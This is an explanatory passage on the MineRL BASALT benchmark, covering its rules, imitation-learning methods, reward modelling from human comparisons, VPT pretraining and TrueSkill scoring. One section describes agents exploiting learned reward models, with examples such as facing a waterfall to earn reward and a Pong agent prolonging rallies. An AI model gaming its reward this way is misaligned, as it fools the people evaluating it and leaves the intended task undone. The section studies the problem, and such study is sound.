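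The organisers also supplied human demonstrations, 40 to 80 per task in 2021 and nearly 14,000 videos in total in 2022. Milani and colleagues report that 95 percent of the 2022 demonstrations succeeded, but they counted a demonstration as a success if the player ended it deliberately instead of dying or running out of time. One FindCave recording counted as a success even though it lasted under two seconds, probably because of a misclick. Another 67 counted as failures because the player found a cave but kept exploring. Such cases make up less than 1 percent of the data, but they show how an automatic score can be wrong even on the easiest task.

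Entrants could still debug their code on other MineRL tasks that have rewards. In one, the agent gets 1 point for each log it collects, so a simulated teacher can answer the comparisons while the researcher looks for mistakes.

### Any method except reading the simulator

BASALT entrants could use almost any method, including hand-written rewards. Researchers using Atari have to ban hand-written rewards because the game's score is already known, and testing an algorithm that used it would teach them nothing about learning from people. Shah and colleagues wanted BASALT to match the real world, where there are no restrictions on how people build AI systems. Any method that solved the task would count as progress. They later reported that entrants had asked barely any questions about the rules.

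The main restriction barred entrants from extracting information from Minecraft beyond what the environment gave the agent. AIcrowd's examples of forbidden information include the distance to the nearest tree and a list of all the blocks around the agent. The ban also applied during training, so an entrant could not use the game's data to reward an agent for being in a village, even if the finished agent saw only images.

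In the comments on his announcement, *BASALT*, Shah said the reason was that nobody deploying a system in the real world can simply extract the state of physical reality. A household robot has to work out from its camera where the table is. One commenter asked whether an entrant could have the game engine generate thousands of pictures of trees, train a tree detector on them and build the detector into the agent. Shah said no, but collecting the pictures through the agent's own view and having people label them would be within the rules, since someone could do the same with real trees.

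The rule is stricter than deployment requires in one respect. Robotics researchers often train in a simulator where they can read the position of every object, and then move the robot into the real world. Shah and colleagues argue that people usually don't have a perfect simulator of the place where the system will work, whereas a BASALT entrant with access to the game's data would have one.

The same commenter thought the benchmark would be more interesting if the designers didn't know the task in advance, so that the agent had to learn it entirely from demonstrations or a description. Shah replied that designers of real systems do know the task, and that he didn't want to ban anything they could do in practice.

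To enforce the rule, the organisers inspected the code of the top entries and retrained those agents. Shah admitted that someone could still cheat by using the game's data to choose hyperparameters and then writing only the chosen values into the code. Outside a competition, the benchmark relies on researchers to follow the rule voluntarily. Milani and colleagues later relaxed the rule slightly to let researchers read other data from the environment during development, as long as the agent acts on images alone. A newcomer who does this should report it, because it can bring back some of the hidden help that BASALT was designed to remove.

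### What the setting leaves out

Mistakes in BASALT harm no one. An agent that wrecks a village will probably lose its comparison, but the next episode starts with the village intact, so the agent can make the same mistake thousands of times during training. A system that handles someone's money or drives a car may do serious damage the first time it makes a mistake. A method that needs many failures to learn caution could therefore do well in Minecraft and still be unsafe to deploy.

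The designer's wishes also stay fixed throughout a task. Each task has one description, and the finished agent acts alone for a few minutes, so it can't ask whether the judge would prefer a taller waterfall. These tasks therefore don't include the kind of exchange needed by a virtual assistant that ought to check before buying Alice's necklace.

The world also has no other people. The game controls the villagers, who can't object or consent to where the agent builds the new house. The judges can mark an agent down for harming the village, but they are only spectators.

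Shah and colleagues' plan to put agents on public multiplayer servers would have filled some of these gaps. The agents would follow instructions in ordinary language, or work out what large project the players were building and help with it, while respecting the server's norms. Players on one server might share building materials freely, for instance, while those on another would consider it theft to take a neighbour's stone. An agent would have to learn which kind of server it was on, and adapt when the players changed their plans.

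The 2022 competition kept the original four tasks, and Milani and colleagues' benchmark added only one task, making a diamond shovel, which has a reward function. Multiplayer tests would also be harder to run, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions could destroy something other players had spent months building. The researchers would need those players' consent and a way to undo the damage.

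## How an agent learns a task from demonstrations and comparisons

Someone who enters BASALT gets recordings of people doing each task, and can ask people to judge what the agent does. Behavioural cloning trains the agent to copy the recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the recordings, then trains the agent on it. Reward modelling learns the reward from people's comparisons between clips. Most beginners will start with cloning, because it is simplest and the organisers supply a working version.

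### Copying the recorded actions

Behavioural cloning treats a demonstration as a long list of questions with known answers. Each question is what the player had seen up to some moment, and the answer is what she did next. The network gives a probability to every possible action, and training raises the probability of the one she took. For a demonstration of *T* steps, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

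*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for the policy they define. This is the cross-entropy loss, which people also use to train image classifiers. If the network gave the player's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave 0.01, the step adds 4.6.

The agent doesn't play the game during training, so a slow simulator like Minecraft doesn't slow training down, and the agent can't get stuck exploring. Problems start when the agent has to play, because a wrong step changes what it sees afterwards. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, since mislabeling one photo doesn't change which photo it gets next.

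Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visited, and that the loss at each step is at most 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that over *T* steps, the policy's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by up to *T*²ε. On some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of *T*.

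For example, imagine an agent walking along a ridge towards a good spot for a waterfall. One wrong step drops it into a ravine where no demonstrator ever went, and it has no examples of how to get out, so assume that every later step is wrong too. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of wrong steps in 1,000 steps (50 seconds of play) is

Σₜ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 368.

Over 2,000 steps it is about 1,136, so doubling the length of the task triples the damage. If the agent could get back onto the ridge immediately after each slip, the expected numbers would be 1 for the shorter task and 2 for the longer one.

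Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is to let the agent play and ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached. They add her answers to the data, retrain the agent and repeat. When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the agent's extra loss then grows roughly linearly with *T*. The expert was a human for steering a car in a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

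DAgger would be awkward to use in Minecraft because a person would have to say which keys they would have pressed, and how far they would have moved the mouse, in a game they weren't controlling. A BASALT entrant could get some of the benefit by recording extra demonstrations that start where the agent got stuck.

### An action that happens once

The organisers' cloning baseline for MakeWaterfall learned to walk up to waterfalls but didn't usually make one. In the competition proposal, Shah and colleagues suggest this was because placing water makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

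Some rough arithmetic supports their guess. The average demonstration lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps. Suppose the player pours water once in that time. A network that cannot predict when the player will pour gives pouring a probability of 1/1,680 at every step. This adds about 8.4 to the loss, with 7.4 from the step where the player pours and 1.0 from all the others combined. If the network learns to recognise the right moment, and gives pouring a probability of 0.5 then and almost 0 at other times, the 8.4 falls by 7.7 to 0.7.

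Now suppose the network gets slightly better at predicting how the player moves, so that the probability it gives her action rises from 0.60 to 0.61 on each of the other steps. This saves

1,679 × log(0.61 / 0.60) ≈ 28.

A tiny improvement in walking therefore reduces the loss more than three times as much as learning the one action the task depends on. But a judge would certainly notice the missing waterfall and wouldn't notice the better walking.

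If the agent always takes the most probable action, it will never pour, but if it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, it will pour about once every 84 seconds, wherever it is standing.

Random choice causes the opposite problem with ending the episode, which players also do once. If the agent gives this action a probability of 0.1 percent at each step, it has a 19 percent chance of still playing after 1,680 steps. Shah and colleagues report in their retrospective that one 2021 team, Obsidian, stopped its agent from ending the episode unless its probability of doing so passed a threshold.

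Another remedy is to give rare actions more weight in the loss. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team voggite did this in 2022. If each action's weight is inversely proportional to its frequency, for instance, the single pour counts as much as all the steps of a common action combined. However, misclicks are rare too, so they also get more weight.

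The team also noticed that the agent should behave differently after pouring, since it then needs to climb down and take the picture. They hand-coded some of these changes, such as making the agent less likely to walk forward once it had started building.

### Inferring a reward with GAIL

Cloning learns which action followed each observation, without inferring the player's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make her behaviour the best available. An agent with that reward function could, in principle, work out what to do in a ravine she never visited.

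Older methods required a great deal of computation. They started with an estimate of the reward function, trained an agent on it, compared its behavior with the demonstrator's, and adjusted the estimate. Each adjustment required another full round of reinforcement learning.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced GAIL to avoid this. As before, let *D*(*s*, *a*) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use *D* for the opposite probability, so their formulas look reversed.) GAIL solves

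min over π, max over *D*: E_expert[log *D*(*s*, *a*)] + E_π[log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))] − λ*H*(π).

The first E averages over the expert's behaviour and the second over the agent's. *H*(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. The discriminator is trained to make the expression large by telling the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the policy is trained to make it small by behaving like the expert.

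Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent plays for a while with its current policy.
2. The discriminator takes one training step towards separating the agent's behaviour from the expert's.
3. The policy takes one step towards higher reward, where the reward is −log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*)).

GAIL never trains the policy to completion on any one version of the reward. It also limits the size of each policy update because its estimates are noisy.

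The agent practises in the environment, so it gets a reward for the situations it actually reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. This should reduce the compounding errors. On a simulated humanoid robot, Ho and Ermon's agents matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. But on Reacher, a simpler task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The experts in these experiments were trained agents, and the scores came from the true reward, so the results have the usual weaknesses of MuJoCo tests.

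GAIL needed a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as it took to train the experts on the true reward. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to speed up training, which seems especially sensible in a game as slow as Minecraft. Training can also be unstable, because the reward changes whenever the discriminator does.

### One function for the reward and the policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace GAIL's two networks with one. It learns a Q-function, where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well from then on. They use a "soft" version that also gives some credit for keeping the policy random. The value of a state is then

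*V*(*s*) = log Σ_a exp *Q*(*s*, *a*),

and both of the things that GAIL learns separately follow from *Q*:

- policy: π(*a* | *s*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) / exp *V*(*s*)
- reward: *r*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ E[*V*(*s*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In the second formula, the reward for an action is its total value minus the value of whatever comes next.

Suppose an agent with a bucket of water stands at the edge of a cliff and can either pour the water (*Q* = 2) or walk on (*Q* = 0). The value of the state is log(*e*² + *e*⁰), or about 2.13, and the agent pours with probability *e*² / (*e*² + *e*⁰), or about 0.88. If the next state has a value of 1 in either case and γ is 0.99, the reward is 2 − 0.99 = 1.01 for pouring and 0 − 0.99 = −0.99 for walking on. So the two values of *Q* determine the policy and, once the value of the next state is known, the reward.

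To learn *Q* from demonstrations, IQ-Learn maximises

E_expert[φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ E[*V*(*s*′)])] − (1 − γ) E[*V*(*s*₀)],

where *s*₀ is a starting state. The expression inside φ is the reward for an action that the expert took, so the first term pushes those rewards up. The second term pushes down the value of the starting states, which prevents the algorithm from simply making every *Q* large. The function φ keeps the rewards from growing without limit. One choice is φ(*x*) = *x* − *x*²/(4α), which rises until *x* reaches 2α and then falls.

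In their retrospective, Shah and colleagues contrast IQ-Learn's single training loop with the "nested training loops" of earlier inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial methods such as GAIL. GAIL's problem is nested (a maximum inside a minimum), although its algorithm just alternates between two kinds of step. IQ-Learn removes the nesting from the problem itself, because once *Q* is fixed, the formula above gives the best policy and only one maximisation is left.

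That maximisation has a single solution in theory, but the proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a *Q* that can be any function, so it doesn't guarantee much about a neural network in Minecraft. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, IQ-Learn needs a separate policy network because it can't sum exp *Q* over infinitely many actions.

IQ-Learn can run offline, using only the demonstrations, or online, where half of each training batch comes from the agent's own practice. Obsidian used the online version in BASALT. Garg and colleagues say IQ-Learn adds fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which should appeal to a beginner.

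With one demonstration of the humanoid robot, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. Ho and Ermon had matched the expert on a humanoid task with GAIL, so some of this gap probably comes from differences in the data or the implementation. On Hopper, the rewards IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But these rewards depend on how the environment behaves, so a researcher can't simply reuse one from Minecraft in another game.

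All imitation methods also inherit the demonstrators' mistakes, such as those of the FindCave players who kept exploring after they had found a cave.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise better behaviour than they can demonstrate, as with the backflipping robot. To use their comparisons, the algorithm needs an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that Shah and colleagues give in the proposal, the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ is

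*P*(τ₁ preferred) = exp(β*R*(τ₁)) / (exp(β*R*(τ₁)) + exp(β*R*(τ₂))),

where *R*(τ) is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one.

With β = 1, this is the rule that B-Pref's Stoc teacher follows. If two clips have total rewards of 5 and 3, it gives

*P* = *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *e*³) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

Only the gap of 2 matters, so totals of 105 and 103 would give the same probability. With β = 0 the person would be equally likely to choose either clip, and with β = 3 she would choose the better one more than 99 percent of the time.

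Stoc starts from a known reward and produces answers. A reward model works in the other direction. The researcher has the answers, and trains a network *r̂* to give each step a reward that makes those answers likely. The loss is again cross-entropy:

*L* = −Σ [μ₁ log *P̂*(τ₁ preferred) + μ₂ log *P̂*(τ₂ preferred)],

where the sum runs over all the comparisons and *P̂* is the probability according to the current reward model. If the person chose τ₁, then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0.

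With a predicted gap of 2 in favour of τ₁, the loss is about 0.13 if the person agrees and 2.13 if she doesn't. The gradient on the predicted gap is also about seven times as large when she disagrees. This helps correct the model when it is wrong, but it lets one careless answer outweigh several good ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the formula assumes something about how people make mistakes, and that the model can infer the wrong reward if the assumption is bad.

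Only the difference between two clips' total rewards affects the predicted preference, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether rewards should be positive or negative on average. Adding 1 to the reward for every step leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But if the agent can end the episode, that extra 1 rewards it for continuing, as happened with Hopper. Someone using a reward model in BASALT therefore has to decide separately how the agent should learn when to stop.

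The whole method is a loop:

1. The agent plays, and software cuts the recording into short clips.
2. A person compares pairs of clips.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
4. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's output.
5. The new policy produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with the environment. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that they trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. Ibarz and colleagues later added demonstrations. They used these to train the policy before the feedback loop began, and also included them in comparisons as clips that were always marked as preferred.

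In the 2021 competition, the team NotYourRL built a version of this loop but ran out of time to collect human judgements, so they generated the labels automatically. They ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with more than 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left the model out of their final entry.

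A model could do well on such labels without learning anything about waterfalls, for example by recognising how people move the camera. The team thought that real human comparisons would have helped. In any case, accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to whether a reward model is good enough to train on.

### How a policy exploits the reward model

Even a reward model trained on honest human answers will be wrong about some behaviour, and reinforcement learning tends to find that behaviour. Suppose people always prefer clips with falling water in the middle of the screen. The model may learn to reward any large patch of white and blue, and the agent may then learn to stand right up against a natural waterfall, facing it. None of the original clips showed this, so people had no chance to prefer another clip over it.

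This has a simple statistical explanation. If 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the behaviour with the highest predicted reward will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. With 10 behaviours, it would be overrated by about 1.5. A policy that searches more behaviours will therefore tend to find bigger errors.

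This is specification gaming with a learned reward instead of a hand-written one. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which played extremely long rallies, is an early example.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence that a reward model can look fine and still produce a poor policy. The researchers simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten environments. For each kind, they trained reward models on 10,000 pieces of feedback, then trained agents on those models without collecting more feedback.

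The reward models' errors on held-out data fell steadily during training for every kind of feedback. In three environments, some of the resulting agents matched the expert. But in others, such as those with the Swimmer and Ant robots, the agents did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward, even though the simulated feedback contained no mistakes.

Exploitation would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't prove that it was the cause. The reward model might also have been too vague to guide the policy, or the reinforcement learning might have worked poorly with it. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by plotting the predicted and true rewards during training. If the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model.

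BASALT has no true reward to plot, so someone has to watch the videos. Collecting comparisons in repeated rounds offers some protection, because people see the strange new behaviour and can vote against it in the next round. Penalising the policy for moving too far from human behaviour also helps, but this requires a policy that already behaves somewhat like a person.

### Pretraining on unlabelled video

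Before the 2022 competition, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues trained such a policy for Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). All the methods above struggle to get started in this game. An agent facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to collect one log. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would have a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of succeeding, or roughly one in a billion billion.

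There is a huge amount of Minecraft video online from which an agent could learn to do better, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at a video and infers the action at each step:

*p*(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*_T).

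This resembles cloning, but the model sees the frames after time *t* as well as those before it. If an inventory screen appears in the next frame, the player must have just pressed the inventory key. A cloned policy would have to predict that key press from the earlier frames alone. The inverse dynamics model got 90.6 percent of key presses right, and it needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy trained on the same recordings. In a later test, the benefit of extra recordings levelled off at around 100 hours.

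They then found about 270,000 hours of video. Many of the videos had the player's face in a corner or showed the wrong game mode, so the researchers trained a filter on 8,800 labelled images and kept about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled these with actions, and a network with half a billion weights learned to predict those actions, using the cloning loss from the start of this section.

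The resulting policy could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and craft simple items, but it was much worse than a person. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors averaged 5.44.

The loss did not reliably track the agent's progress. On the contractors' recordings, the loss started getting worse after seven passes through the training data, but the agent's behaviour in the game did not get worse at that point. Baker and colleagues say this often slowed their work. A beginner who clones a policy should expect the same problem and watch the agent play instead of relying on the loss curve.

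### Adapting the pretrained policy

VPT learned to do what players in videos tend to do, which is rarely the task someone wants done. Baker and colleagues first adapted it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more relevant dataset. They used recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. The fine-tuned policy made 59 times as many wooden planks as the original and crafted stone tools, which the original never did.

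They also fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning, with a hand-written reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A policy that started from random weights received almost no reward and never reliably collected logs. The best result came from pretraining, then cloning on videos of the early game, then reinforcement learning. The table shows how often this agent and human players with the same goal got each item within ten minutes.

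| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent's progress depended on a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. VPT's training videos showed people smelting iron in furnaces, but an agent needs many other items before it can smelt. Without the penalty, the agent lost skills such as smelting while learning to chop wood, and it stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes.

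The same penalty should make a reward model harder to exploit, since it keeps the agent close to things that people do. (VPT's own reward was hand-written, so the experiment didn't test this.)

For the 2022 competition, the organisers gave entrants VPT and a baseline that fine-tuned it by cloning each task's demonstrations. The team KAIROS combined nearly all the methods in this section. According to Milani and colleagues, the team attached a reward model to VPT and trained the reward model on people's comparisons. The agent then learned from that reward and from IQ-Learn's objective at the same time, with penalties for departing from the demonstrations or changing too quickly between updates.

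### The same stages in language models

Developers train language models in much the same way. According to Milani and colleagues, developers first train a large model on a general objective, such as predicting the next word, and then use human feedback to redirect it towards the task they care about. The summarisation model in Shah and colleagues' proposal is one example.

| Stage | Minecraft agent | Language model |
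|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predict the next action in 70,000 hours of video | Predict the next word in a large body of text |
| Imitation | Clone demonstrations of the task | Clone answers that people wrote |
| Comparisons | People compare clips of play | People compare answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Train on the learned reward | Train on the learned reward |

The first two rows use the same cross-entropy loss, and the third uses the same kind of reward model. So a newcomer who has debugged a reward model in Minecraft will recognise most of the parts of chatbot training and the ways they go wrong.

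Pretraining is easier with text than with video because the words themselves serve as labels, so it doesn't require an inverse dynamics model. Text also lets people tell the model what they want. VPT's only input is the game, so apart from some early experiments with video captions, the only way to get it to make a waterfall is to fine-tune it.

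## Scoring agents by human comparison

In BASALT, people judge entrants' agents on tasks such as making a waterfall by comparing the agents with each other, rather than giving each a mark out of ten. One reason, according to Milani and colleagues, is that it is hard to know what mark to give an agent that completes half a task, or whether two judges mean the same thing by a seven.

### How a match works

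The 2022 competition ran each match like this:

1. The organisers chose a fixed set of world seeds for each task. Minecraft generates a world from its seed, so two agents with the same seed start in the same place with the same surroundings.
2. Every agent attempted the task in these worlds while software recorded videos.
3. A website picked a task at random, then two agents whose comparison would do most to reduce the uncertainty in the ratings.
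4. A judge read the task description and watched the two agents' videos from the same seed, side by side.
5. The judge chose the left player, the right player or a draw.
6. The TrueSkill rating system updated both agents' scores.

Judges also answered more specific questions, such as whether the animal pen had a gate and whether the animals could escape. They then had to justify their overall choice in at least 100 characters. An agent can win a MakeWaterfall match without making a waterfall. One judge justified such a choice by writing that the left player couldn't climb the mountain, while the right player "didn't finish the tasks" but at least knew how to move around.

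Small mistakes in the instructions can affect the judging. The 2022 form for MakeWaterfall said that players took the picture by throwing a snowball, as they had in 2021, but the new agents pressed escape instead. A judge who took the form literally might have concluded that nobody had taken a picture.

### Turning answers into ratings

Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live, its online gaming service. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) represents uncertainty about each player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A player's performance in each match varies around their skill with standard deviation β, and whoever performs better wins.

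On the usual scale, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.33), and β is half the starting σ, about 4.17. If one player's skill is higher than another's by β, the better player wins about 76 percent of the time.

Suppose that W beats L and that draws are impossible. The update first combines all the sources of uncertainty:

*c*² = 2β² + σ_W² + σ_L²

It then measures how far ahead W already was:

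*t* = (μ_W − μ_L) / *c*

The new means are

- winner: μ_W + (σ_W² / *c*) × *v*(*t*)
- loser: μ_L − (σ_L² / *c*) × *v*(*t*)

and each player's variance σ² becomes

σ² × (1 − (σ² / *c*²) × *w*(*t*)).

Here *v*(*t*) = φ(*t*) / Φ(*t*) and *w*(*t*) = *v*(*t*) × (*v*(*t*) + *t*), where φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t* and Φ(*t*) is the area under the curve to the left of *t*. Both *v* and *w* are large when the result is surprising and close to zero when it isn't.

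For two new agents, *c*² = 34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4 = 173.6, so *c* is about 13.18. The means are equal, so *t* = 0, *v* = 0.798 and *w* = 0.637. Each mean moves by

(69.4 / 13.18) × 0.798 ≈ 4.2,

which takes the winner to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8. Each variance falls from 69.4 to 69.4 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.637) ≈ 51.8, so both standard deviations fall from 8.33 to about 7.2.

If the winner then plays another new agent and wins again, its mean rises by only 2.5, because it was already the favourite. If it loses instead, its mean falls by 4.2. The new agent's mean moves further in both cases (down 3.3 or up 5.7), because less is known about it.

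To allow for draws, TrueSkill uses a margin ε and treats two performances within ε of each other as a draw. Two equally skilled players then draw with probability

2Φ(ε / (√2 × β)) − 1.

If 10 percent of matches between equally skilled agents are draws, ε is about 0.7. If 80 percent are draws, ε is about 7.6, so one agent has to do much better than the other before the judge picks a winner.

A draw still provides some information. In an example from Heungsub Lee's Python package *TrueSkill*, two new players draw. Their means stay at 25, but their standard deviations fall from 8.33 to 6.46, because the draw is evidence that their skills are similar. (Microsoft's explanation of TrueSkill says that such a draw doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but Herbrich and colleagues' formulas agree with the package.) However, the draw gives no evidence about which player is better, which a competition needs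 in order to rank them.

Someone who uses this package to score agents should check two settings. The default draw probability is 10 percent, which is far too low for BASALT. The package also adds a little uncertainty before every match because human players improve with practice, but this is unnecessary for a trained agent whose weights no longer change.

### Combining the four tasks

An agent that finds caves well may build terrible houses, so each task has its own TrueSkill ratings. The organisers wanted a single winner, and they didn't want the task with the widest spread of ratings to decide the whole competition. They therefore normalised the ratings within each task before averaging them:

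(*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1)

In this formula, *x* is an agent's rating, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. They are not the μ and σ that TrueSkill estimates for one agent.

The original plan was to divide by σ alone. Shah and colleagues explain that this goes wrong when all the agents behave alike, because σ is then tiny and dividing by it turns tiny differences into large ones. For example, suppose three agents differ clearly at making waterfalls but are equally hopeless at building houses:

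| Agent | Waterfall rating | House rating | Average, dividing by σ | Average, dividing by max(σ, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 25.1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| B | 25 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 28 | 24.9 | 0 | 0.56 |

The waterfall ratings have a σ of 2.45, so A gets −1.22 and C gets 1.22. The house ratings have a σ of 0.08, and dividing by it gives A 1.22 and C −1.22. The three agents therefore tie overall, although C is much better at waterfalls and the house ratings differ only by noise. With σ floored at 1, the house scores stay at 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and C wins.

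Something very similar happened in 2021, when every entry scored between −0.12 and 0.18 on BuildVillageHouse, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Without the floor, the published scores would put Obsidian first and KAIROS, the actual winner, fourth. The floor was a sensible choice, but a ranking can depend heavily on how scores are averaged.

### Draws and unstable rankings

In 2021, a small group of hired contractors made thousands of comparisons before the agents' rankings became reasonably stable. Milani and colleagues report that about 80 percent of the answers were draws, so only about one comparison in five favored one agent over the other.

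The order of the top three teams was uncertain. Their average scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while TrueSkill's standard deviation for an agent on a single task was typically around 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the difference between two teams' averages has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, about four times the gap between first and third place. Shah and colleagues say another evaluation could plausibly have ranked these three teams differently, though all three were well ahead of the rest.

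The public leaderboard was much worse. Paying judges throughout the competition would have been expensive, so the organisers relied on volunteers and planned to make entrants compare other teams' agents whenever they submitted a new one. They also held a prize draw for contributors. The leaderboard still got too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different. For months, teams could learn almost nothing from the leaderboard about whether their changes had helped. The organisers later recommended making such a leaderboard accurate or removing it.

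For 2022 they recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers needed a long record of accepted work and had to pass a quiz about Minecraft. The organisers read the justifications and discarded 417 answers, for instance because the text was irrelevant or copied from another answer. That left 3,049 answers from 65 people, with far fewer draws than in 2021:

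| Task | Answers | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 44% |

The agents had improved, because they started from VPT and could all move around the world. But Milani and colleagues warn that the change of judges may explain the difference. The 2022 matches also included two human experts and an agent that acted at random, all absent from the 2021 results, and judges can easily pick a winner when one player is an expert. The fall in draws is therefore weak evidence that judges had become better at telling the entries apart.

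Ranking agents also takes many more games than a simple calculation suggests. According to Microsoft, ranking *n* players takes roughly *n* × log₂ *n* two-player games if the better player always wins. For the 17 players in the 2022 evaluation, that is about 70 games per task. The organisers used about ten times as many. In BASALT, the better agent doesn't always win, many matches are draws, and the system picks close matches because their results are the hardest to predict. A beginner who wants to know whether a small change to an agent helped will need many comparisons, and may find that most are draws.

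### What the scores can't show

A TrueSkill rating measures an agent relative to the agents it played. If every entry improved by the same amount, the ratings would stay the same. Shah and colleagues therefore caution that scores from different years are hard to compare. GoUp won in 2022 with an average of 0.73, and KAIROS won in 2021 with 0.67, but the difference is not evidence that GoUp was better.

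Milani and colleagues observe that the more serious entries in 2022 scored about the same as those of the year before, and infer that the extra entrants were mostly less experienced. They may be right, but the similar scores can't support the inference, because the agents from the two years were never compared with each other.

The ratings also don't show whether an agent is good enough to use. The top-rated agent might still succeed far less often than a person would, as the best cave-finders did in 2021. The more specific questions are useful because a result such as how often an agent found a cave can be interpreted without knowing who its opponents were.

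According to the competition proposal (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), nobody can replicate the scores exactly, because different people may judge the same two videos differently. But the organisers expected the scores to be reproducible, meaning that a second evaluation would give similar results. They planned to show judges examples of good and bad attempts first, and to run enough matches for individual differences to average out.

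Adding more judges wouldn't correct a bias that most of them share. If people tend to prefer agents that move smoothly, for instance, more judges will only make that preference clearer. Shah and colleagues didn't consider this a major problem for a competition, where entrants are supposed to satisfy the judges. They acknowledged that in a real application, someone would have to check that the judges' preferences matched what mattered.

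### A fixed set of opponents

BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, partly solves the problem of comparing agents from different years. Milani and colleagues released it in 2023, with 361 hours of demonstrations and all 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 evaluation. The comparisons cover 13 teams, the cloning baseline, the random agent and the two human experts, who also co-wrote the paper. They include 27,905 individual judgements, counting the answers to the specific questions, and about 114,000 words of justification.

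A researcher with a new agent can record it on the published test seeds, then ask judges to compare those videos with the released ones. The existing comparisons rank the 17 players, so the new judges only need to place the new agent among them. Milani and colleagues also released the website that shows videos to judges and the code that calculates the ratings.

The human experts averaged 2.43 and 2.17, far above GoUp's 0.73. The baseline scored −0.32 and the random agent −1.35. No trained agent did better than the humans on any of the specific questions. These questions also help locate an agent's weaknesses. In FindCave, for example, GoUp was reasonably good at going to places likely to have caves but struggled to find one, which suggests that its cave detector was the problem.

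The random agent is a useful check on the judges. It should score badly on nearly every question except the one about harming the village, because it does too little to cause much damage. If it scores well on house design, something has gone wrong with the judging.

Milani and colleagues also used software to classify the tone of the justifications as positive, neutral or negative. About 92 percent were positive in matches that included a human expert, compared with 65 percent for the baseline and 63 percent for the random agent. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, even though their ratings were far apart. One likely reason is that judges were explaining why the winner won, so a match against a terrible agent could still produce a positive comment. Tone is therefore a poor substitute for the judges' choices.

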